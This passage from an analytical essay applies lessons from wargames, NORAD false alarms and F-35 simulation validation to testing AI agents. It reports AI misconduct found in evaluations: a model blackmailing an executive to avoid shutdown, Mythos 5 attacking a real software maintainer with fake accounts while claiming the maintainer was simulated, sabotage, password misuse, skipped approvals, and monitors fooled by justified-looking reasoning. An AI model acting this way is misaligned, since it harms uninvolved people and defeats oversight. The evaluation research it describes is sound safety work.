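Less variation is to be expected from a judge with a starting point, so the size of the difference is more informative than its direction. Under free adjudication, each judge gave contradictory rulings on roughly one action in seven.

The choice of judge seemed to matter less. Replacing Opus with Gemini changed 17.5% of outcomes under free adjudication, but inconsistency alone would have changed about 14.7%, leaving only about 3 percentage points for any real difference between the judges. The gap was similar under semi-rigid rules, and nine games are too few to be confident that it exists.

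An overall success rate can hide most of these changes. Under the fixed rules, 271 of the 378 actions succeeded. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of those rulings, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so its total was 279. These changes can matter a lot when a conclusion involves only a few events. One of the exercise's published findings depended on 15 rulings, and every rerun changed how often it appeared.

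The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer-reviewed, and Epstein's own organization produced the exercise. The experiment also doesn't show which rulings were right. Fixed rules give the same answer every time, even if it is wrong. Here, they started with the player's own claimed chance of success and added a bonus if the player listed more arguments for the action than against it. The players claimed an average chance of 58.5%, and the rules gave them 74.3%. If the rules were too generous, repeating the rulings would never reveal it.

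Epstein has not yet tested whether judges vary this much when they grade AI agents, but considers the usual arrangement, in which a judge model chooses a score from written criteria, closest to free adjudication. Ahlqvist and colleagues have some direct evidence that procedure matters in grading AI agents too. A judge that scored one quality at a time agreed with human ratings better than one that scored every quality in a single response, as Petri's judge does by default. They used the one-at-a-time method for evaluation awareness and for how well each audit kept to its scenario.

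Testers can easily measure a judge's consistency by having it score every transcript twice. Suppose it flags 6 of 200 runs as sabotage each time, but only three runs are flagged both times. The rate is 3% each time, but researchers who read the first set of flagged transcripts could reach quite different conclusions about the agent's motives from those who read the second. With so few cases, people should read all nine flagged transcripts before drawing conclusions from them.

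Many agent tests have a second umpire, because the auditor model also determines what the agent's actions achieve during the run. It can determine whether a password works, whether a colleague believes a lie or whether anyone notices a deleted file. Downes-Martin's advice applies here too, so researchers should record the auditor's important rulings and the assumptions behind them, and check whether other reasonable rulings would have led the agent to act differently. Scoring the finished transcript twice can't show this, because the agent has already responded to the auditor's rulings.

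### Scripted events in agent tests

Scripted events include a planted password, an unusually broad permission, an honest route that cannot succeed, and an invented record of failed attempts, like those UK AISI gave to GPT-6 Astra. Each deliberately creates a situation that might be rare in deployment. This is often the only practical way to study the situation, but it changes what the result means.

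Suppose an agent finds a colleague's password in a test and misuses it in 30% of runs. If agents find a usable password in one in 2,000 real jobs, and behave as they did in the test, the rate of misuse in deployment is 0.30 × 1/2,000, or 0.015%. That is much lower than 30%, but it would still mean 150 cases in a million jobs. A laboratory needs to know both how often agents misuse a password they find and how often they find one. The test measures only the misuse rate, so the frequency of finding passwords has to come from records of real work.

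The calculation is harder when a scenario combines several unusual events. Multiplying their separate frequencies is usually wrong, because they tend to occur together. A company that hides illegal emissions is also more likely than most to order people to stop asking about them. In the audits by Ahlqvist and colleagues, this combination led GPT-5.5 to take drastic action when it also could not reach a human.

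A password left in an open file gives the agent an opportunity to misuse it, but an instruction to finish the job at any cost also nudges the agent toward doing so. Both may be realistic. Managers do put pressure on people, as the simulated manager in Voroshilov's investment firm did. How realistic the instruction is depends on whether real users write that kind of instruction, and how often.

Nudges may account for a lot of measured sabotage. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar found that sabotage by Google's Gemini agents dropped almost to zero when they reduced the nudges and improved the realism, but they made both changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Testing the agents in both the crude and the realistic environment, with and without nudges, would separate the two effects. If sabotage was common with nudges and rare without them in both environments, the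 nudges would be the main cause. If it was common only in the crude environment with nudges, realism would matter too, perhaps because the agent took the nudge as a sign of what the testers wanted.

Harsh tests are still useful because serious failures may require conditions that are rare in any one job but nearly certain to occur somewhere among millions. A test that waited for these conditions to arise naturally would need an enormous number of runs, and one that left them out would miss the failures. Engineers test aircraft for engine failure for the same reason, although most flights never have one. A near-zero failure rate in realistic scenarios without nudges is therefore encouraging for ordinary use, but it is little evidence of how an agent would behave under pressure with no options left.

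Realistic audits can also remove situations that occur in deployment. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 was the model most likely to comply with blunt harmful requests, which their realistic audits replaced with subtler ones. Some real users make blunt requests, so the lower score from the realistic audits partly reflects the absence of those requests from the test. The realistic audits also introduced new ways to fail. Their more detailed system prompts sometimes required approval before certain steps, and Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes took those steps without it.

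Testers can find out what a scripted event contributes by running a second version that changes only that event.

| Scripted event | Comparison version | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague's password in an open file | The same file, plus a slower official way to request access | How often the agent uses the password only because it has no other way |
| Permission to edit far more than the task requires | The same permission, plus a written limit on its use | Whether the agent had misunderstood what it was allowed to do |
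| Every permitted tool returns an error | One permitted tool works | How much the misbehavior depends on being stuck |
| An instruction to finish at any cost | The same deadline without those words | The effect of the nudge |

Epstein's list of wargaming lessons includes a related fault, in which researchers steer an AI toward a behavior and then report that the AI "chose" it. Researchers can avoid this by showing before any run that the other path is reachable, for example with a rule-following script like the one suggested for the investment firm. If no honest path works, they can still report what the target model did, but they shouldn't describe it as a preference for the dishonest path.

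### Cyber ranges without defenders

Scripts can also make a test too easy for the agent. In some of the cyber ranges that Braje describes, human attackers compete against human defenders. If an AI agent attacks a network that nobody is defending, it can try thousands of passwords and set off every alarm without being stopped, and the same weakness will still be there the next day.

Millennium Challenge had a similar gap. Van Riper reports that Red's terrorist groups carried out 13 successful attacks in the surrounding region, but he saw no sign that they affected Blue. In most cases, he attributed this to the exercise's controllers never ruling on what the attacks had achieved. The exercise counted the attacks but did not simulate the effects of a damaged port or a frightened ally, so the count is weak evidence of how useful the attacks would have been.

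Leaving the defender out of a test can change the results greatly because attacks have many steps. Suppose two agents complete a 30-step attack every time on an undefended range, so both get a perfect score. If a real defender has a 5% chance of detecting and stopping the first agent at each step, that agent will finish about 21% of its attacks (0.95³⁰). If the second agent works more quietly and the chance is only 1%, it will finish about 74%, which makes it far more dangerous. These figures assume that each step carries the same independent risk, but in practice the risk can change during an attack, since one alarm may lead staff to search the whole network.

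Testing on an undefended range is still useful for measuring whether an agent can find and exploit weaknesses. An agent that fails there will probably also fail against the same network with competent defenders. If it succeeds, it has the technical skill, but an organization with good monitoring might still stop it.

Missing defenders cause a different problem in tests of conduct. An agent that knows nobody is watching has no reason to delete logs or disguise its traffic, so the test can't show whether it would do so if someone were watching. It also can't show whether the agent would stop if an administrator objected. A test on a range with no defenders could therefore overstate what an agent can achieve and miss some of the worst things it would do.

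Testers who add defenders must make more decisions about adjudication. Ordinary security software that raises alarms and blocks accounts is close to rigid adjudication. It applies its rules consistently, but an agent that learns those rules can avoid triggering them. Human defenders adapt, but they are expensive and vary between runs. A language model could play the defenders more cheaply, but it might flag an attack because its instructions mention one. Testers could check for this by giving the same model records of ordinary activity and counting its false alarms.

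Whichever kind they use, testers should decide before the first run what the defenders can see, how quickly they can act and what they may shut down. If testers change any of this after seeing a result, they should keep the earlier runs and report them separately.

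## When participants mistake simulation for reality, or reality for simulation

Exercise staff have to decide who needs to know that an attack is simulated, and make sure they know. Someone who mistakes a simulated attack for a real one may respond with real weapons. Someone who mistakes a real emergency for part of an exercise may do too little, or do something they would never knowingly do to real people. The armed forces have recorded both kinds of confusion, and an AI agent has now attacked a real person whom it described as simulated.

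### Test data on a live warning display

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching. The missiles came from a test scenario that had accidentally entered the live warning computers. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the error to President Carter in a memo, which Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*. According to Brown, NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was not real, so they correctly followed the procedure for a mass raid.

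Officers caught the error quickly because the warning system had more than one path. Some satellites and radars also sent their data directly to the Pentagon and to the headquarters that controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Within about a minute, officers there saw that these sensors were working normally and had detected nothing. A conference of senior officers ruled the attack false less than six minutes after the first alert. (The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counting from when the data appeared.) Brown wrote that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces, but that fighters and the airborne command post from which a president could direct a war had taken off.

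The realism of the data made the mistake more dangerous. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that, unlike earlier false warnings, this one had the pattern of an all-out attack on command centers, bombers and missiles. Realistic data is useful for testing warning software, but it meant the operators could not find the error by studying the display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes how the alarm woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, who was about to call Carter when he learned it was false.

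The popular story that a technician loaded a training tape into the wrong computer is unproven. The U.S. Space Force describes a planned test of new software, which was meant to use an off-line backup system. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, tells the technician story and adds that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. That added claim conflicts with Brown's account of the nuclear forces, although Brown had an interest in reassuring the president.

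NORAD could prevent a repeat without knowing the cause. At first, it barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. It then set up a separate test center for $16 million. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, describes the center as functionally equivalent to the live system. NORAD could therefore keep its tests realistic with no route for test data to reach the operators' screens.

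Before the new center was ready, a different fault caused two more false alarms. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explain that NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts to check the lines. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On June 3, 1980, a faulty circuit changed some of the zeros to twos, and bomber crews started their engines. Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The fault recurred and sent out false warnings again, and the crews went back to their aircraft. NORAD then changed the line checks to a format that doesn't mention missiles.

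The senators also asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that followed a stream of false data. From January 1979 through June 1980, officers held 147 conferences about detections of possible threats to North America, and none turned out to be an attack. After that experience, they could reasonably expect the next warning to be false too.

### A real hijacking during an exercise

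On September 11, 2001, the military center responsible for air defense over the northeastern United States was several days into an exercise called Vigilant Guardian. At 8:37:52 a.m., staff at the FAA's Boston air traffic control center called to report that a hijacked plane was heading for New York and to ask for fighters. The 9/11 Commission's *Improvising a Homeland Defense* quotes the reply: "Is this real-world or exercise?" The caller said it was not an exercise or a test, and the air defense staff promptly ordered two fighters to battle stations. Aviation Week (2002) reports that the air defense center's commander, Colonel Robert Marr, also wondered whether the hijacking was part of the exercise.

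This confusion apparently delayed the response by only seconds. The Commission's account gives better explanations for the failure to intercept the plane, which hit the World Trade Center nine minutes after the call. The hijackers had turned off the device that identified the plane to controllers, so the air defense staff didn't know where to send the fighters. The official procedures were also designed for a traditional hijacking, in which the plane would be easy to find and there would be plenty of time to consult senior officials.

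A former member of the Commission's staff later went through the center's recordings for a draft post, *9-11*. No exercise events were taking place on the operations floor when Boston Center called, but a simulated radar feed apparently started at around 9:30, while staff were searching their screens for a hijacked plane. An officer, probably the one in charge of the floor, told everyone to switch the simulation off, and an announcement with the same instruction followed within ten seconds. The post concludes that the exercise did not interfere with the response. The recordings support this, but it helped that an officer recognized the false tracks immediately and that the operators could switch them off.

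The staff were also right to ask, because the exercise gave them good reason for doubt and someone outside it could answer in a few words.

### An exercise seen from outside

Outsiders can be confused too. In November 1983, NATO staff rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. They knew it was an exercise, but Soviet intelligence was watching, and the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert.

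Accounts still differ on how alarmed the Soviet leaders were. In a 1984 estimate, US intelligence analysts concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. In 1990, a board that advised the US president on intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union had been genuinely worried, but the historian Simon Miles has since argued that the war scare is largely a myth. The alert is consistent with both views, because a cautious government might prepare its aircraft during a rival's nuclear exercise without expecting an attack.

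### How exercises keep the two apart

Exercises commonly use four safeguards:

- **Message prefixes.** Participants begin and end their messages with a word such as "exercise", so that someone who receives one by mistake will know what it is.
- **A reserved phrase for real emergencies.** British and Commonwealth forces say "no duff" when, for example, a soldier is really injured. The phrase works only if nobody uses it as part of the exercise.
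- **Authority to stop.** Exercise control can halt play at once, and safety rules often let any participant call a stop.
- **Separation from live systems.** Simulated data stays on equipment that has no connection to real warning systems or weapons.

NORAD's original line checks had no clear label. Only a few digits distinguished a routine test from a report of a nuclear attack, and a single faulty circuit could change them. A prefix on the 1979 data would have helped only if the operators' display had shown it.

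Prefixes and reserved phrases rely on participants knowing that they are in an exercise. If testers want to know how an AI agent behaves in deployment, they usually can't tell the agent that it is in a test. They can still label what the agent doesn't see, such as the records of its network traffic, so that colleagues and outside security teams can recognize the traffic as part of a test. But the agent will have to work out which parts of its situation are real, and this can affect how it behaves.

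### What a model says about its situation

In the 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 handle email for a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. In one version, the researchers told the model to consider whether it was in a test or in real use before acting. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test.

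Claude may have behaved better because it believed it was being tested, but the researchers didn't control what it believed in each run, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. For example, the model might have read the emails carefully in some runs and hastily in others. Careful reading could make it both more likely to notice that the story was contrived and less likely to choose blackmail.

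An invented example shows that this could produce a large gap by itself. Suppose a model commits blackmail in 5% of 100 careful runs and 60% of 100 hasty ones, and what it says about its situation has no effect on these rates. It says it is in a test in 80 of the careful runs and 10 of the hasty ones.

| What the model says | Careful runs | Hasty runs | Blackmail | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is in a test | 80 | 10 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 11% |
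| The situation is real | 20 | 90 | 1 + 54 = 55 | 50% |

The rates are far apart even though the model's belief made no difference. The model could also choose an action first and then describe the situation to fit it. An experiment can avoid these problems by changing only the information about whether the situation is real. UK AISI tried this after one of its tests went wrong.

### A real project taken for part of a challenge

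In July 2026, UK AISI ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity challenge that gave it access to the public internet. The model had permission to attack certain networks. Järviniemi and colleagues report that it also tried to get malicious code into a software project maintained by a real person who had nothing to do with the challenge. It used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer and tried to manipulate other AI coding assistants. It referred to the people it was attacking as "personas" and incorrectly stated that they were simulated.

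Mythos 5 correctly believed that it was in a cybersecurity challenge but misjudged what was part of it. Such challenges can include imitation websites and invented employees, so a model can reasonably wonder whether a person is real. The investigators wanted to know whether misleading clues had led Mythos 5 to make an honest mistake. If so, better information should have stopped the model.

They tested this by editing the compaction summary from which the model continued its work. The experiment worked as follows:

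1. They produced a summary of the model's work up to the point at which it was about to submit the malicious code.
2. They replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "personas", with neutral ones.
3. They added up to 16 edits pointing to a real person with no connection to the challenge. For example, one edit made clear that the model was on the live public internet, and another that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise.
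4. They let the model continue from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access wrote the results of its commands, so it could not harm anyone.
5. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

The investigators ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of editing, from no edits to all 16. This is stronger evidence than the comparison in the blackmail study because the investigators controlled what information the model received, although they could not control what it concluded.

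After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered the direct questions correctly, but its behavior did not change. Even with all 16 edits, including one that put the maintainer outside the authorized targets, it continued the attack in every sample. The investigators counted preparing a further attack as continuing, so not every sample included a new attempt to deliver malicious code.

They then added a section saying that the external accounts were real and telling the model not to attack them. Attacks fell to 3 in 25 runs. The instruction clearly helped, but with so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 3% and 31%. The edited summary still listed steps of the attack as things to do next, so the model had conflicting directions. In ordinary use, a prohibition would more often come from the system prompt or the user, and might have more influence there.

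Like Mythos 5, five other models in this seven-model comparison, all except Claude Opus 5.5, frequently continued the attack in circumstances where they answered, when asked, that it would harm real people. The result depended partly on how the question was worded. When the investigators asked just whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behavior was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

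This limits how useful it is to ask a model before deployment whether a plan is acceptable. A correct answer shows that the model can recognize the problem when someone raises it, but not that it will consider the problem during a long task.

### Eight models in simulated challenges

The replays all started from one incident, so UK AISI gave eight models the 100 simulated scenarios described earlier to see whether the behavior occurred more widely. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it didn't.

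| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
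| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The figures for Astra and Sol are slightly higher than the 29% and 6% in UK AISI's separate report on Astra, but the ranking is the same.

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had a rate of zero, but the reasons in the last column make GPT-5.5's result less reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles, so it might attack if the obstacles were smaller or it were better at overcoming them. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the right reasons, but it also often suspected an alignment test. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low because 153 of its 200 runs ended early, when the model reached the limit on how much text it could handle.

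All these environments were simulated, so the investigators also checked the models' reasoning for statements about simulation. They distinguished between two ideas. A model might think that a service such as GitHub, where programmers share code, is an imitation built for the challenge, or it might think that its tool results are fabricated and its commands never ran.

In the majority of their runs, most of the models considered whether internet services were simulated. However, all the models except Astra stated more often that the services were real, and many runs contained both views at different points. Astra was also the only model to state in most runs (89%) that its tool results were fabricated.

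Astra was correct, since a language model was writing the results. This makes its attack rate hard to interpret, because it might behave differently on the real internet. But its attacks were still outside its instructions, and in 99% of the runs in which it attacked, its reasoning mentioned possible real-world consequences. For Mythos 5, the figure was 40%.

### Reasoning that favors the task

The investigators think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the conclusion that would let it finish the task influenced how it assessed the evidence. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real and counted them in the models' answers. All of them favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model.

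For example, Mythos 5 took the project's file of instructions for Claude as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, but many human programmers use Claude and keep such a file. The model also argued that the challenge had to be solvable, that attacking the project was the only route left, and that the designers must therefore control the maintainer. This argument is circular because it assumes that the project was part of the challenge. In other answers, Mythos 5 treated dates in 2026 as evidence of a simulation, although it had been deployed in June 2026.

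In the 25 replays with all 16 edits, the investigators asked after every turn whether the maintainer was real. The longer Mythos 5 had spent on the attack, the more often it said the maintainer was simulated. New evidence doesn't seem to explain the change. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in these replays and found that, on balance, the evidence pointed away from any link between the maintainer and the challenge in 18 of them and toward a link in only one.

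A general lack of ability is also unlikely to explain these errors, because Mythos 5 made more of them than less capable Anthropic models did. However, a model that correctly concludes the maintainer is real is unlikely to make bad arguments that the maintainer is not real. The count therefore partly reflects how often each model reached the wrong conclusion, not just how badly it reasoned. The change during the attack is better evidence of motivated reasoning because that comparison involves only Mythos 5.

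In the replays, a simulator played the maintainer, so Mythos 5's conclusion was true there even when its arguments were bad. It might have detected that something was artificial without being able to explain why. The investigators think this is unlikely to account for the results, since Mythos 5 considered in only 9% of the replays whether its tool results were simulated. But that figure comes from its written reasoning, and models don't always write down what they detect.

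Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the models' own words, which nobody can independently verify. They also tested only cybersecurity tasks, so the results may not apply elsewhere. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions helped them complete tasks, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to check this.

Anthropic has analyzed similar incidents of its own, including one in which Mythos 5 was also attempting a cybersecurity challenge. According to Järviniemi and colleagues' summary, Anthropic also found that the model's reasoning was biased toward describing its targets as simulated, and that other Claude models had related problems. The agreement is useful because Anthropic studied different incidents, but the two groups shared findings while they worked, so their interpretations were not completely independent.

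Anthropic also found that the program it used to review transcripts afterward would probably have missed one of its incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. If a monitor accepts an agent's claim that a victim is simulated, it will make the same mistake as the agent.

### When "it thought it was simulated" is a defense

If a model correctly believes that its victims are simulated, that can be a good reason to doubt a test result, because the model might have left real people alone. But this defense requires the model to be good at telling simulated people from real ones, and the July incident showed that it can get this wrong when a real person is involved.

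Models in deployment also describe real situations as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. That small share could account for a large part of the harm. Suppose an agent mistakes reality for a simulation in 0.76% of real jobs, and misbehaves in 30% of those jobs and 0.1% of the rest. In a million jobs, it would misbehave in about 2,280 with the mistaken belief and 992 without it. A laboratory that dismissed every test run in which the model mentioned a simulation would, in this example, be ignoring the source of about 70% of the misbehavior.

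The 30% and 0.1% are invented, and a laboratory would have to measure its own figures. The calculation also assumes that the belief causes the misbehavior. But the model may be engaging in motivated reasoning, describing people as simulated because it is already attacking them. If so, convincing it that they are real might not help much, as the 16 edits suggest.

The investigators recommend treating misbehavior as important evidence of a problem even when the model says it is in a simulation. This seems right, as long as testers don't also use the rate in the simulation to predict the rate in real use. Astra's 32% is evidence that it sometimes ignores the limits of its task, but it would be a poor estimate of how often Astra would attack a real project.

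### Keeping a realistic sandbox closed

A crude sandbox might give a simulated manager an email address ending in ".test", which can't belong to anyone on the real internet. An agent may recognize this as artificial, so testers who want realism will use an ordinary-looking address. If someone then mistakenly connects the mail server to the internet, the agent's message could reach a real person with no reason to doubt it. More convincing simulated work can do more harm if it gets out, as the realistic missile data did on NORAD's screens.

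Testers can keep sandboxes realistic if they isolate them, as NORAD did when it moved its realistic tests to separate computers. A sandbox can use ordinary names and addresses as long as these lead only to machines inside it. Testers should block all other connections by default and check the block with a script that tries to get out. An instruction to stay inside the sandbox also helps, but Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 replays despite an explicit instruction, which is too often if real people are within reach.

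The same applies to investigations after an incident. When NORAD tried to reproduce its fault on the live system in June 1980, it sent bomber crews to their aircraft a second time. UK AISI replayed the July attack hundreds of times, but it used a simulator with no internet access, so even runs in which Mythos 5 continued could not affect the maintainer.

Testers also need evidence that doesn't come from the agent. In 1979, officers could check the false attack warning against satellites and radars that didn't depend on NORAD's computers. In an agent test, a record of network connections kept outside the sandbox can show whether a message left the sandbox, regardless of what the agent wrote about its surroundings. A monitor could compare that record with the list of permitted targets before reading the agent's reasoning. The monitor should also be able to stop the run immediately, like the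 officer who had the simulated radar switched off.

An agent should be able to ask whether a target is real and get a useful answer. In UK AISI's Astra scenarios, an automatic reply told the model to use its best judgement and continue. This lets hundreds of tests run without staff, but it is roughly like responding to the air defense center's question on September 11 by telling the center to decide for itself. Some models took a general message to continue as permission to attack. In tests with any connection to real systems, the automatic reply could instead tell the agent to leave the target alone until a person has answered.

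It would be harder to give agents an equivalent of "no duff". To see how the model would respond, the investigators had to run a simulation containing false statements that it was on the live internet. Using the emergency phrase this way in a military exercise would make people less likely to believe it the next time. A model doesn't remember the test, but if transcripts or descriptions of such tests enter its successors' training data, they may learn that claims of reality are often false. Developers could reserve one signal for real emergencies and never use it in a test, but they would have to keep users and attackers from imitating it. They would also have to leave it out of ordinary work, or the agent could infer from its absence that it was in a test.

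## Checking a simulation against real operation

A sandbox can be secure, detailed and convincing to an agent and still give results that don't hold in deployment. The only direct way to check is to compare its results with what happens in real operation. The Pentagon did this for a simulation of the F-35 fighter before relying on it. OpenAI made the comparison after deployment, checking its forecasts of how often its models would misbehave against how often they did.

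### The F-35's simulated battles

Real pilots fly a simulated F-35 against simulated enemies in the Joint Simulation Environment, at a naval air station in Maryland. The military needed the simulator to finish the aircraft's initial operational test, because open-air ranges couldn't reproduce the number and variety of modern air defenses. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, wrote in its report for fiscal year 2020 that the only other place to evaluate the F-35 adequately was combat. *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a chapter of DOT&E's 2022 report, reports that the 64 simulated trials made up 42% of the required mission trials. In 22 of them, the F-35s had to stop cruise missiles.

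The simulated aircraft had to perform like the real one, including the way it combines information from its sensors. GTRI, a research institute at Georgia Tech, helped check this by comparing data from the simulation with data from flight tests. DOT&E had warned that without such data, the simulation could mislead the officials deciding whether to buy the aircraft.

However, the Pentagon wanted the simulation for situations that the test ranges couldn't reproduce, so flight tests couldn't supply data for them. Nobody had a recording of a real F-35 fighting through dense modern defenses, for example. Confidence in the simulated trials therefore had to rest on evidence that each part of the simulation was accurate and that the parts worked together correctly.

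The work took much longer than planned. A government team took over from Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer, in 2015 and expected to finish in 2017. In its 2021 F-35 chapter, DOT&E reported that the schedule had slipped by nearly a year for every year that passed. The team had underestimated how hard it would be to combine Lockheed's digital model of the aircraft, called "F-35 In-A-Box", with many other models and then validate the result. Outside reviewers concluded in 2021 that the project needed more money and people.

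Some of the most persistent faults were in how the models interacted. By October 2022, the accreditation authority considered 74% of the evidence packages for individual components likely to pass, but the team still had to validate the whole system. A legal dispute over F-35 In-A-Box also contributed to delays in updating the simulation. The F-35 Joint Program Office (2024) told Congress that it had settled the dispute in March 2024, after nearly five years of litigation.

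AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test center, credits a change in late 2022 with speeding up the approval. The test team waiting to use the simulation joined the people validating it and took over management of the program. This brought in flight-testing experience, but it also meant the simulation's users helped produce the evidence for approving it, so DOT&E's separate review was a useful safeguard.

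The F-35 program's executive committee accredited the simulation "with limitations" on September 1, 2023, and the test team completed all 64 trials that month. DOT&E reported that the simulation still had 65 known deficiencies, but it had examined the plans for working around them and judged that the tests would be adequate. The Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 in March 2024.

This approval was for a stated use, and it didn't carry over to later versions of the aircraft. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, in the annual report for fiscal year 2025, describes plans to deliver a model of the next software version before anyone had validated it. The program expected to finish validation and get formal approval in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. DOT&E called it "unacceptable" that the program had contracted for only one further update of the aircraft model after the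 release due the following year.

### How OpenAI forecasts a model's behavior

An AI developer has an advantage over the Air Force, because it can observe millions of real uses soon after a release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used this to check forecasts for several of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Their method, called deployment simulation, works as follows:

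1. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that the researchers aren't yet tracking.
4. A grading model counts each kind of misbehavior, using instructions that the researchers then leave unchanged. The rate in the simulated replies is the forecast.
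5. After the release, the same grading model applies the same instructions to real conversations with the new model.

Using the same grader before and after is important because if the researchers changed its instructions in between, they couldn't tell a change in the model from a change in the measurement. But a consistent grader can still be wrong, and if it misses a kind of deception both times, the forecast will look accurate.

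The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations came from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data, and the researchers removed identifying information. The researchers also excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so the main results are about ordinary chat.

In the main test, the researchers forecast 20 kinds of misbehavior by GPT-5.4. Eleven involved harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence on the model. Most of the rest were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

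The researchers registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so the new forecasts were blind even though the model was already in use. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 afterwards from old data, so those are weaker evidence.

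### How good the forecasts were

Over the three releases, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 10 cases per 100,000 replies counts the same as a rise from 10 to 100. The correlation covers 60 pairs of rates, one for each category in each release.

A correlation this high is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others, so copying the previous model's rates would get most of the ordering right. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for copying the rates of GPT-5.2, the previous model.

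Predicting which way a rate will move is a harder test for the simulation. The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These cover nine kinds of harmful content. Over the three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the challenging prompts in 7.

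The size of this gap depends partly on how the researchers scored ties. Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts were for extremist content, which none of the models produced in response to those prompts. The researchers counted the resulting predictions of no change as wrong. Without those three cases, the challenging prompts were right in 7 of 10. The simulation still did better, and it doesn't require anyone to write a separate test for each kind of misbehavior.

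The simulation did not beat the assumption that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The researchers had chosen a score in advance that penalizes a forecast according to how unlikely it makes the observed number of cases. If the forecast rate is p and the grader finds K cases in N replies, the penalty is:

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

In 11 of the 20 categories, the simulation had a lower penalty than assuming no change from GPT-5.2, but its average penalty was slightly higher. Common kinds of misbehavior influence this average most, and the simulation would have had the better average without one of them, fabricated facts. It forecast 127 fabricated facts per 100,000 replies, when the real rate was 322 and GPT-5.2's had been 268. The test is therefore poor evidence that simulating is worse than assuming no change, but it does not support the claim that simulating is better.

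Williams and colleagues report that the simulation came closer than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favors the simulation because assuming no change does badly in these categories by definition, and nobody knows before a release which ones they will be. A fairer argument for the simulation is that assuming no change can never warn of an increase. A laboratory might accept somewhat larger errors in return for a warning that a problem is about to get worse.

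### The worst forecast

The researchers measure the size of an error by dividing the larger of the forecast and observed rates by the smaller. This error factor is 2 whether the forecast is half the observed rate or double it. The researchers add half a case to each count so that the factor is defined even when there are no cases.

The table shows six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

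| Misbehavior | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.2's rate | GPT-5.4's real rate | Simulation's error factor | Error factor if assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |
| Extremist content | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
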